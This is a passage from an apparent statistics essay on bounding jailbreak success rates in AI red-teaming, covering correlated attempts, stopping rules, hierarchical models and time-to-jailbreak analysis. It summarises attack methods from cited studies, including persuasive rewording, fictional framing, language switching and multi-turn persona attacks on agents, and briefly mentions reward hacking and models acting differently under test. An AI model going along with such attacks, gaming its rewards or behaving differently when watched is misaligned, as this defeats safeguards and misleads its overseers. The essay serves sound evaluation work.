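If each of the ten campaigns contained 50 attempts, the limit of 26% per campaign is less pessimistic than it looks, because it agrees exactly with the usual calculation. Treating the 500 attempts as independent gives a limit of 0.6% per attempt, and at that rate a campaign of 50 attempts would succeed 26% of the time. The two calculations differ when campaigns are longer. With 5,000 attempts in each, the independent model gives a limit of 0.006% per attempt, which implies that an attacker with only 50 attempts would succeed at most 0.3% of the time. But if the testers in each campaign settled early on an approach that was never going to work, most of the 50,000 attempts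 added no information, and only the limit of 26% per campaign still holds.

For the campaigns to be independent, each has to start afresh with a different operator or seed and no shared knowledge, which is hard to arrange when the operators talk to one another. In the prompt-injection competition, participants could see which strategies worked on one model and adapt them for others. Most models there faced 130 to 160 different attackers. If 150 independent attackers had all failed against a model, the upper limit on the chance that another such attacker would succeed would be 2.0%, however many prompts they had sent.

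Automated attackers are easier to isolate. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares programs that choose which known attack to try next. Some learn from earlier requests in the same run, so their results for different requests are linked. The experimenters ran each learning program through the requests in five different orders and wiped its memory between runs, but all five runs used the same requests. Even if no attack succeeded in any of the five runs, the upper limit on the chance of a success in a run would be 45%.

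### Attackers who improve

Sometimes testers want to know how likely attackers are to succeed by the end of a campaign. Suppose their chance of success rises steadily from zero at the start to *r* at attempt *n*. The chances add up to about *nr*/2. If no attempt succeeds, the upper limit on that sum is 3, so the upper limit on *r* is about 6/*n*. For 500 attempts this is 1.2%. The upper limit on the average chance over the run is still 0.6%, the same as for a constant rate, but the chance at the end is twice the average.

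The limit depends heavily on how attackers improve, which a run with no successes can't reveal. If the chance of success grows with the square of the number of attempts, the limit on the final rate is about 9/*n*, or 1.8%. If attackers have no chance until they discover a useful trick after 400 failures, and a constant chance from then on, only the last 100 attempts count and the limit is 3%.

Improvement also raises the number of successes to expect in later attempts. At a constant rate of 0.6%, another 500 attempts would produce three successes on average. If the rate has been rising steadily and continues to rise at the same pace, starting from the largest final rate compatible with the clean run, they would produce nine on average.

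Evidence on how fast attackers learn is mixed at best. In the competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the overall success rate climbed over time. This is some evidence against rapid collective learning. But the total combined newcomers with people who had been practising for weeks, so individuals could have improved without changing the overall rate. The result also may not apply to a red team of a few experts working on one system for a month. Such a team could check for improvement by publishing its results in the order it obtained them.

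### When the testers stop

The rule for ending a test also affects the limit. Suppose the only success in a run comes on attempt 500. The upper limit is 0.95% if the testers had planned to make exactly 500 attempts, but 0.60% if they had planned to stop at the first success.

The p-value covers all results at least as favourable to the system as the observed one, and this set differs between the two plans. With a fixed 500 attempts, it contains every run with at most one success, wherever it falls. At a success rate of 0.6%, such runs occur 20% of the time, so the test does not reject that rate. With the plan to stop at the first success, the set contains only runs whose first 499 attempts fail, which occur 5% of the time at the same rate.

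Both procedures have at least 95% coverage if the testers follow their stated plan. Many statisticians find it odd that an unfulfilled intention should affect the limit. A Bayesian calculation avoids this problem because the probability of the record is proportional to *p* · (1 − *p*)^499 under either plan, so a uniform prior gives a limit of 0.94% both times. Anyone who prefers p-values needs to know the plan, and testers who choose it after seeing the results could always claim the lower limit.

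If testers plan to stop at the first success or after 500 attempts, the probability of 500 failures is still (1 − *p*)^500, and the limit is 0.60%.

Stopping early also lowers the success rate pooled across many requests, because harder requests receive more attempts. The programs in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* try each request until the first success, up to five attempts. Suppose half of the requests always succeed and the other half never do. The mean success rate across requests is 50%, but each easy request uses one attempt and each hard one uses five, so only one attempt in six (17%) succeeds. The scheduling experiments avoid this problem by reporting the fraction of requests that succeeded within five attempts and, separately, the average number of attempts.

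Stopping at the judge's first positive verdict has the opposite effect, because it selects for the judge's mistakes. One attack that Monteuuis and colleagues tested could try up to 10,000 variants of a prompt and, in the standard setting, stopped when the judge first called an answer harmful. When they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The fall disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge in the final evaluation. Some of the apparent jailbreaks were borderline answers that happened to get a harmful verdict.

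Repeated testing during development can make an upper limit too low even if every run is sound. Suppose a developer fixes each jailbreak the testers find, orders a new run of 500 attempts, and repeats this until a run is clean, meaning that no attempt succeeds. If the fixes leave the true rate at 0.6%, each run has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance that at least one of ten runs is clean is 40%. The final report would give an upper limit just below the true rate, and readers could not correct for the earlier runs, possibly as many as nine, without knowing about them.

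## Checking the fit and widening the limit

When a red team records several successes, it can check whether one constant rate fits them, using only the number of attempts and successes in each family of prompts. If the fit is poor, the team can raise its upper limit. If there are no successes, the team can't check the fit, so any allowance for related attempts has to come from other evidence.

### Ten successes in one family

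In the earlier illustrative run of 500 attempts, all ten successes fall in one group of 50, here a family of prompts. The overall rate is 2%, and the exact 95% upper limit is 3.4%. But attempts in that family succeed 20% of the time, and the upper limit for that family alone is 32%. The 2% rate also fits the other nine families poorly, because at that rate all 450 of their attempts would fail in only about one run in 9,000.

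Pearson's chi-square statistic measures this disagreement. For each family, testers subtract the expected number of successes from the observed number, square the difference and divide by the variance that a constant rate implies. A rate of 2% predicts one success per family, with a variance of 50 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.98. The statistic is therefore

X² = [(10 − 1)² + 9 · (0 − 1)²] / 0.98 ≈ 92

If the rate were constant, X² would average about 9, which is the number of families minus one for the fitted rate.

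Testers usually get the p-value for an X² of 92 from the chi-square distribution, but Cowan and Lista warn that this works only when the expected counts are large. For small counts they suggest simulation. The testers would keep the total at ten, scatter the ten successes at random among the 500 attempts, recalculate X², and repeat this many times. Here they can skip the simulation because no arrangement gives a larger X² than ten successes in one family. The p-value is therefore the exact probability that all ten fall in a single family, which is about 4 in 10 billion.

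The chi-square distribution gives a p-value about 600,000 times smaller. Cowan and Lista prefer a statistic based on the likelihood ratio, whose distribution approaches chi-square faster as counts grow. Here it equals 48 and gives a p-value about 600 times too large. These errors don't change the conclusion about ten successes, but they can matter in closer cases. If a run has two successes, both in the same family, X² is 18.1 and the chi-square distribution gives a p-value of 3.4%. The exact probability is 9.8%, so a tester relying on the chi-square distribution would wrongly report a poor fit at the 5% level.

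The absolute cut of 18.3 described earlier would reject every constant rate, since the lowest X² is 46, at a rate of 6%. The testers could then truthfully report that their test excludes all jailbreak rates above 1%. But the test also excludes every rate below 1%, so the statement would be worthless as evidence of safety.

### Scaling the error

An upper limit should rise when the fit is poor. A simple way to achieve this starts from the dispersion, which is X² divided by the number of families minus one. For the ten-family run it is 92/9, or 10.2, and its square root is 3.2. The testers multiply the standard error of the overall rate by this factor. In the normal approximation, the limit is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate:

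- without scaling, 2% + 1.645 × 0.63% = 3.0%
- with scaling, 2% + 1.645 × 2.0% = 5.3%

Particle physicists use the same correction when they average measurements that disagree. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) multiplies the error on such an average by a scale factor

S = √(χ² / (*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of measurements. It does this only when S would exceed 1, so a good fit never makes an error smaller. The reasoning is that at least one experiment has probably underestimated its error. Since nobody knows which one, the group assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. The average itself stays the same, and a reader who disagrees can divide the published error by S. If χ²/(*N* − 1) is very large, the group may refuse to use the average at all, or may replace the calculated error with an educated guess. The review names no threshold, but a value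 of 10.2 would be a strong candidate.

S assumes that all the measurements are of the same quantity, which doesn't quite suit red-teaming. If experiments measuring the mass of one particle disagree badly, somebody has made a mistake, but families of prompts can really have different success rates. The scaled error is still meaningful. With families of equal size, it is the error the testers would get by treating the ten family rates, one of 20% and nine of zero, as ten independent observations, rather than treating the 500 attempts as independent.

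Scaling the error works well when counts are large and the families differ moderately. In the earlier example of ten groups of 1,000 attempts, the group rates scattered twice as widely as they would if the rate were constant, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 67% of the time. Scaling the error raises this to about 92%. Coverage is still below 95% because the testers estimated S from only ten groups. Replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.26, from Student's t-distribution, removes the shortfall.

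The scaled limit can be too low when few attempts succeed. If two attempts in 500 succeed, both in the same family, the scaled limit is 1.06%. The exact binomial limit is higher, at 1.25%, even though it assumes that all attempts are independent. The normal approximation causes this error. Testers should not report a scaled limit below the exact one.

A worse problem arises when weak families are rare. Suppose one family in ten, on average, has a success rate of 20% and the rest are immune, so the true mean is 2%. A run on ten randomly chosen families will include no weak family 35% of the time. The testers will then see no successes and report a limit of 0.6%. Over many runs, the exact binomial limit lies above the true mean about 64% of the time. Switching to the scaled limit whenever there are successes raises this only to about 65%, because nearly all the errors come from runs with no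 sign of misfit.

### Models with a rate for each family

Hierarchical models give each family its own success rate and describe how those rates vary. They differ mainly in how much one family's results affect the estimate for another.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives each task in a benchmark its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters the analyst also estimates. The estimates for tasks with few questions therefore also use data from the other tasks. The calculation has no simple formula, but the Bayesian beta-binomial method in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* needs only a few lines of code. It draws 10,000 possible pairs of mean rate and concentration from the prior and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. It then resamples the pairs by weight and computes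 the interval from the resampled pairs.

For the ten-family run, the best-fitting beta-binomial model has a mean rate of about 1.6% and a correlation within families of about 0.36. To get an upper limit without a prior, testers can keep every mean rate that fits nearly as well as the best one, using the usual likelihood cut for 95% confidence. This gives a limit of about 14%, far above the scaled limit of 5.3%, because the beta model allows for families with much higher rates than any in the run, and ten families are too few to rule them out. Even if a type of prompt made up 26% of all families, a random sample of ten would miss it 5% of the time.

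*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) instead groups prompts by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), and assumes that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate. Each cluster's rate has its own uniform prior, so results in one cluster don't affect the estimates for the others. With the ten families as clusters, the method gives a 95% limit of 5.2% on their average rate.

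The uniform priors inflate the limit when successes are rare. If no attempt succeeds in any of the ten families, the limit is 3.0%, five times the binomial limit. Spreading the same 500 attempts over 20 families raises it to 5.1%, although testing more families should give the testers more information about the average. Before any data, ten independent uniform priors make it about 95% likely that the average success rate is between 32% and 68%. That is a strange starting point for a system that refuses almost everything, though it may be reasonable for a benchmark on which models get half the questions right.

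| Method | Assumption | Limit with ten successes in one family | Limit with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | One constant rate | 3.4% | 0.60% |
| Scaled normal error | All errors too small by the same factor | 5.3% | Undefined |
| Separate uniform priors | Rates in different families are unrelated | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Beta-binomial | Family rates follow a beta distribution | 14% | 0.60% to 26%, depending on the correlation |

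None of these limits is simply right. The 5.2% limit covers only the ten families tested, while the 14% limit is meant to cover families that the testers might have drawn but did not. The binomial limit is the hardest to defend, because real success rates can be very uneven. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on a defended model, and 1.77% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, they would have broken about 83% of the requests at least once, but they broke only 22%.

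The 14% also depends on the beta distribution having the right shape, which it may not. *Escaping Alignment* reports that jailbreak success over repeated attempts does not grow quite as a beta distribution implies. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* fits a weighted sum of several beta distributions, which can have more than one peak. But this sum has more parameters, and ten families are too few to estimate them.

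### A run with no successes always fits

If no attempt succeeds, the best-fitting constant rate is zero. The expected counts and their variances are then zero too, so X² is zero divided by zero and can't be used to detect any correlation.

A few successes hardly help the check detect a poor fit. With ten families of 50, a single success gives an X² of 9.0 whichever family it falls in. Two successes can't show a poor fit at the 5% level, because they land in the same family 9.8% of the time by chance. At least three are needed, since three all land in one family only 0.9% of the time by chance. So the check has no power for results with fewer than three successes, on which developers would base their strongest safety claims.

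Fitting a more elaborate model doesn't get around this. Feng and colleagues predict the share of requests that attackers will break in *N* attempts from the share *A* that they broke in a smaller number *n*:

predicted share = 1 − (1 − *A*) · (*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted beta distribution. If no attack has succeeded, *A* is zero and the best fit has α = 0, so the predicted share is zero however large *N* is. The method did well when Feng and colleagues tested it on attacks that often worked.

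The testers therefore have to get the correlation from somewhere else. One source is an earlier campaign against a previous version of the system, although the developer may since have fixed the families that made those results correlated. Another is a positive control on which the same prompts do succeed. The control has to resemble the target, because the correlation can vary between models. For one attack, the correlation estimated from Feng and colleagues' data is 0.06 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 on GPT-4.1-mini. If ten families of 50 attempts each produce no successes, the beta-binomial limit is 1.3% with the first value and 3.6% with the second.

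Partial successes in the run itself may be more relevant, because they come from the system under test. If a judge that grades answers finds no full success but 20 partly compliant answers, 11 of them in one family and one in each of the others, X² for these answers is 47 and the dispersion is 5.2. Setting the dispersion equal to the design effect, 1 + 49ρ, gives a correlation of about 0.09. If full successes cluster to the same degree, which is hard to check, the upper limit on their rate rises from 0.60% to 1.6%.

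Testers who have none of this evidence can report the limit for a range of correlations. Feng and colleagues' data imply correlations from 0.06 to 0.6, with a median of 0.23. For ten families of 50 without a success, the limit is 1.3% at the low end of that range, about 3% at the median and 8.4% at the high end. The limit is 0.60% only if the correlation is zero.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

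A run without successes gives more information if testers can measure how close each attempt came. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million will look safe in any practical number of samples. But developers can often calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model's output probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it.

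The method extrapolates how the riskiest query's elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. It converts each query's elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of how rare each score is. If the line holds, −ln *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000, −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is a probability of 1.7%.

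Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, however, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, and 34% of forecasts were too low. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. Both methods give best estimates, so some forecasts should be too low, but a 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

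The straight line can also fail systematically. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They split the prompts at random, so a change in the kind of prompt between test and deployment can't explain the error.

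Schwarzer and Niekum show that a forecast tends to be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. No method can infer the missing prompts from ordinary ones that carry no information about them. As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

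Other methods make rare failures happen more often and then correct for it. In importance sampling, testers draw answers from an altered model that fails more readily, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of under-coverage, where the altered model rarely produces failures that matter for the original.

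A made-up case shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the original model fails in one way once in a million answers, and in a second way nine times in a million. The altered model shows the first failure in 10% of answers but the second in only one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 answers will contain about 100 failures of the first kind and has a 99% chance of containing none of the second. The estimated failure rate will then be about one in a million, with an apparent error of about 10%, when the true rate is ten in a million. As with a faulty judge, the testers' data would look consistent.

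Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of reaching each level of severity given the level before it, then multiplies these chances together. Six stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million, and testers can measure each stage with a modest number of samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but concentrate on partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Both methods need a good measure of progress towards the failure, and may miss dangerous answers that appear without warning signs.

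The most direct evidence on forecast errors comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, generated new replies with the model awaiting release, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used these counts to forecast rates, which they then compared with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rates. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

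The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scored it. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many. A binomial limit would not have covered this error. For example, if the forecast had come from two cases in 100,000 conversations, the 95% upper limit would have been 6.3 per 100,000. The team attributes most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools behaved. Without those differences, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

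### What a report should state

Readers can't check the fit from a total alone, so the most useful addition to a red-team report is a table of attempts and successes for each family. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* goes further, recommending records of individual attempts and failure rates for different numbers of attempts. With individual records, readers could group the attempts differently, for example by tester or topic, and repeat the check.

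For the ten-family run, the report would give X² as 92 with its simulated p-value. It would also give the exact binomial limit of 3.4% alongside at least one wider limit and the assumption behind it. For a run with no successes, it would state that the fit could not be tested and give the limit for several correlations, with the source of each. It should also explain how the testers chose the families, because a limit on the average over all families means little if the testers chose them for convenience.

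Kaur proposes a reporting template that testers would complete for each category of harm. They would give the exact number of events and trials in the same unit, the number of answers per prompt, and the correlation or an upper bound on it. They would also report an exact binomial limit and one that models the correlation. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Testers should also choose the smallest effect they want to detect before the run, and report it.

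For some kinds of harm, the template calls for developers to admit that testing can't settle whether a model is unsafe. Suppose an unsafe model produces the harm at a certain rate and an acceptable one at half that rate. If the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 independent attempts without a success can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur wants developers in that position to say so and name the other evidence they rely on.

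Taking the lowest limit from several reports can be misleading. The Particle Data Group normally quotes the strongest published limit on a quantity and rarely combines limits. In red-teaming, the same practice would favour tests with the least sensitive judges and the most repetitive prompts, unless the limits included corrections for both.

Current disclosures fall well short of the template. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate. None of the documents described how the attempts depended on one another. An outside reader could therefore calculate a binomial limit for that one result but would have no basis for widening it.

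## When no single success rate exists

Even a complete table of attempts and successes describes only particular testers using particular methods at a particular time. A jailbreak rate depends on who is attacking and what they already know, so one group's upper limit may not apply to the next group. This is hardly a problem in particle physics, because at a given collision energy a particle's production rate is the same whoever looks for it and does not rise once the particle is discovered.

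### Attackers choose, copy and share

An attacker needs only the method that works best. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small, older open model, with the same 50 harmful requests. According to their model judge, success rates ranged from 6% for translating the request to 100% for rewording it persuasively. The average, 47%, is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks one of the eight at random, but anyone who has seen the results would choose persuasion. Against Llama 2-7B, persuasion worked on only 22% of requests and a science-fiction framing did best, at 30%. Attackers therefore need to search for the best method once per system.

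Attackers who find a working technique can share it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible techniques, of which one works 90% of the time and the rest never work. A red team picks 500 of them at random and tries each once. It has a 55% chance of seeing no successes, in which case it reports an upper limit of 0.6%. That limit is correct for people who pick techniques at random, since their success rate is 0.09%. But once somebody posts the working technique online, everyone who copies it succeeds 90% of the time, even though the system has not changed.

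The rate can also fall as companies patch public jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new wording. Patches can be uneven. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed about the same or rose. If one company's system keeps refusing, attackers can switch to another company's.

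The same study shows how much skill matters. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques were universal jailbreaks in at least one field. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations from the same techniques, and 385 were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations and 231 of the red-teamer's 500 were universal. The 95% upper limit from the random search on Grok 4.5 is about 7.7%, but the expert's success rate was 77%. Both figures are sound, but they depend on how the combinations were chosen, so Grok 4.5 has no single jailbreak rate.

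### From test prompts to real use

The assumption that links test prompts to real use can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose real attackers write some requests in plain English and encode the others, for example in Base64. Let *a* be the success rate for plain requests, *b* the rate for encoded ones, and *w* the share of real attempts that are encoded. The overall rate in real use is

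(1 − *w*) · *a* + *w* · *b*

If testers make 500 plain attempts without a success, the upper limit on the plain success rate *a* is 0.6%. They have tried no encoded requests, so the encoded success rate *b* could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 5% of real attempts are encoded, the overall rate could be as high as 5.6%. Making 50,000 plain attempts without a success would lower this only to 5.0%. If attackers notice that encoding works, the encoded share *w* rises towards 1 and the upper limit on the overall rate rises towards 100%.

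Testers could assume that encoding never makes a request more likely to succeed, which brings the limit back to 0.6%. Or they could assume that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. The real rate is then at most ten times the test rate, which puts its upper limit at 6%. The second assumption fails if attackers use a kind of request that is missing from the test, or concentrate on one that was rare there.

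Kaur treats a representative test as a requirement separate from sample size. Kaur also requires that a good result reflect safety in general, since a model may have learned to handle the prompts in the test. More attempts of the same kind don't help meet either requirement.

### Effort to the first success

Testers can instead measure the number of attempts, hours or dollars an attacker needs to get the first success. This suits reusable jailbreaks, because an attacker who has one may not need another.

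Many campaigns end without a success. If a campaign stops after 20 hours, we know only that a first success would have taken longer than that. Excluding these campaigns makes success look too easy, and counting them as permanent failures makes it look too hard. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan-Meier estimator.

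The estimator updates the chance of "survival", here the chance that no jailbreak has yet succeeded, each time a campaign succeeds. If *n*ₖ campaigns are still running just before the *k*-th such time, and *d*ₖ of them succeed then, the estimated chance of having no success by time *t* is

S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) · (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) · …

with one factor for each success time up to *t*. Campaigns that stop early count in *n*ₖ for as long as they run, and then drop out.

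In an example with ten campaigns, one succeeds after 10 hours, three stop without success after 20, one succeeds after 30, and the other five stop without success after 40. Ten campaigns are running at the first success and six at the second, so the factors are 9/10 and 5/6. Their product is 0.75, which means an estimated 25% chance of a jailbreak within 40 hours. Dividing two successes by ten campaigns would give 20%.

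The method assumes that campaigns that stopped early had the same chance of success as those that continued. The 25% figure is probably too high if three testers gave up because they were making no progress, but probably too low if they were the most skilled testers and their employer needed them elsewhere.

If no campaign succeeds, the estimated chance of success and its usual variance estimate are both zero at every time. Testers then have to go back to calculating a limit from the number of campaigns. If all ten campaigns had run for at least 20 hours without success, the earlier limit of 26% for ten campaigns would apply to success within 20 hours. If only seven of them had continued to 40 hours, the limit for 40 hours would be 35%.

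### A multi-turn study of AI agents

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) applied this method to AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search or email. The study used 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, for 176 prompts. For each prompt, one model planned up to ten strategies, each of which used an innocent-looking persona and split the harmful task into steps. A second model then guided the target agent through the steps, with at most ten turns per strategy, while judges checked for refusals and completed steps. A jailbreak required the agent to complete every step, and testing on a prompt ended at the first jailbreak.

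Among five models from 2025, the share of English prompts that led to a jailbreak within ten strategies was 85% for Qwen3-Next, about 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for GPT-5.1 and about 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Every unsuccessful campaign used all ten strategies, so the final Kaplan-Meier estimate equals the fraction of prompts that succeeded. The time-based approach still shows how early the successes came. Talokar and colleagues summarise this by adding up the fraction of prompts jailbroken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. If half of the prompts succeed on the first strategy and the rest never do, the total is 5. If the same half succeed only on the tenth strategy, the total is 0.5. The ordinary success rate is 50% in both cases.

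Their confidence intervals treat the 176 prompts as independent, although they come from only 44 tasks. If all four wordings of each task had the same outcome, the interval around GPT-5.1's 44% would widen from about ±7 percentage points to ±15.

Talokar and colleagues also repeated the English plans in six other languages on three of the models. The table shows how the success rate rises if an attacker may use any of the seven languages.

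| Target | English | Most successful single language | Any of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 89% (French) | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 53% (Hindi) | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 69% (Urdu) | 82% |

On GPT-5.1, attacks in any single language succeed on at most 53% of prompts, but trying all seven languages succeeds on 77%. Talokar and colleagues present this as the risk from switching languages. Part of the increase may come from repetition, since seven languages allow up to 70 strategies per prompt, compared with ten in English alone. Talokar and colleagues found no clear difference between English and any other language in how likely each strategy was to succeed on GPT-5.1. Running 70 strategies in English would show how much the languages themselves contribute.

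Some prompts are much harder than others. If every prompt had the same chance of success in a given language, and outcomes were independent across languages, about 99% of prompts would have succeeded on GPT-5.1 in at least one of the seven languages.

### Hours and dollars to a universal jailbreak

For the strongest defences, the only result may be how much effort testers spent without succeeding. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a constant rate, the upper limit would be one per 1,000 hours. But hours from different people are not interchangeable. If 300 people had spent ten hours each, the result would put no limit on what an expert might find in an eleventh hour of work.

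Timm and colleagues measure effort in money. Their random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming the attacker already has their software. The cost also depends on how the attacker searches. For chemical weapons on Grok 4.5, an attacker who first tries each technique on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than half succeed, would spend an estimated $102. An attacker who skips this check and tests every technique on 103 requests would spend $719.

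The search found nothing for Claude Fable 5 in any field or for Grok 4.5 in biology. Both therefore have the same lower limit of $14,200, and we can't use it to tell which model is harder to break. It is also best read as a limit on the average cost. If the average were $14,200 and every technique had the same chance of working, about one attacker in ten would succeed for less than $1,500.

The search also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues expect such attacks to be particularly effective against the most robust systems, though more expensive to run. The $14,200 figure therefore applies to attackers who combine fixed techniques at random, and a better-equipped attacker might pay less.

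### Failing a task and being unable to do it

In a dangerous-capability test, one confirmed success is enough to show that the system has the capability. Kaur points out that if a procedure would falsely report a success only 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by 100. If successes are rare even for capable systems, a failure barely changes those odds.

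Failure may reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the system to show what it can do. Talokar and colleagues scored how much of each harmful task an agent carried out, on a scale from 0 to 100. With five strategies per prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.2 under an attack method designed for chatbots and 28.0 under their own. In tests on Qwen3-Next, using a weaker model to plan the attacks lowered the average score from 69.7 to 58.8. Using weaker models only to carry out the attacks and act as judges made little difference. An evaluator who tried only the chatbot method might have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost incapable of these tasks, or almost always refused them.

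The score also depends on the budget. Increasing the number of strategies from five to ten raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 28.0 to 32.3. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security, no active defenders and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but two later OpenAI models did in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain the difference.

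*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 give a 95% lower limit of 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success, and 11 out of 11 give 76% for GPT-6 Astra.

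If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, its lack of successes gives an upper limit of 22% on its success rate. That is low enough to show that the model was worse at this task than the later models, but far too high to show that it could not do the task. With a 22% chance per run, an attacker who made ten runs would succeed at least once 92% of the time. The limit also applies only to AISI's tools, instructions and budget.

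Before the later models succeeded, nobody could be sure that the network could be breached, so Sol might have failed because the test was impossible. The later successes ruled that out, as a positive control would, but they did not show that AISI had elicited Sol's best performance. No upper limit on Sol's success rate, however low, could have predicted how its successors would perform.

A capability test can also measure how much a system helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI help or the internet alone. With AI, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) without it, which is not a significant difference.

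A standard 95% interval for that difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Adding 7 points to 6.6% would double the completion rate, so the trial cannot rule out that AI made beginners twice as likely to finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that AI had no effect. The models are from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about later ones.

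### Where a rate limit is still useful

Kaur defends rate limits for harms that are fairly common. Suppose an unsafe model would give harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. Getting no harmful answers on 138 independent prompts halves the odds that the model is the unsafe one, and getting none on 458 cuts those odds to a tenth of their original value. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough for either.

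One harmful answer to those 520 prompts would still be evidence for the safer model. An unsafe model would give about five on average, so seeing only one lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nearly seven. But that answer also proves the model can produce the harmful output. The result is reassuring if the concern is how often ordinary users will see such answers, but not if a single answer could help somebody build a weapon.

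Upper limits on a rate make most sense when nobody is trying to cause the harm. People who ask a chatbot about medicine, for example, don't search for or share the wording most likely to produce a dangerous mistake. If testers can draw a representative sample of real questions, the rate of dangerous mistakes is much more like a particle's production rate, at least until the users or the system change.

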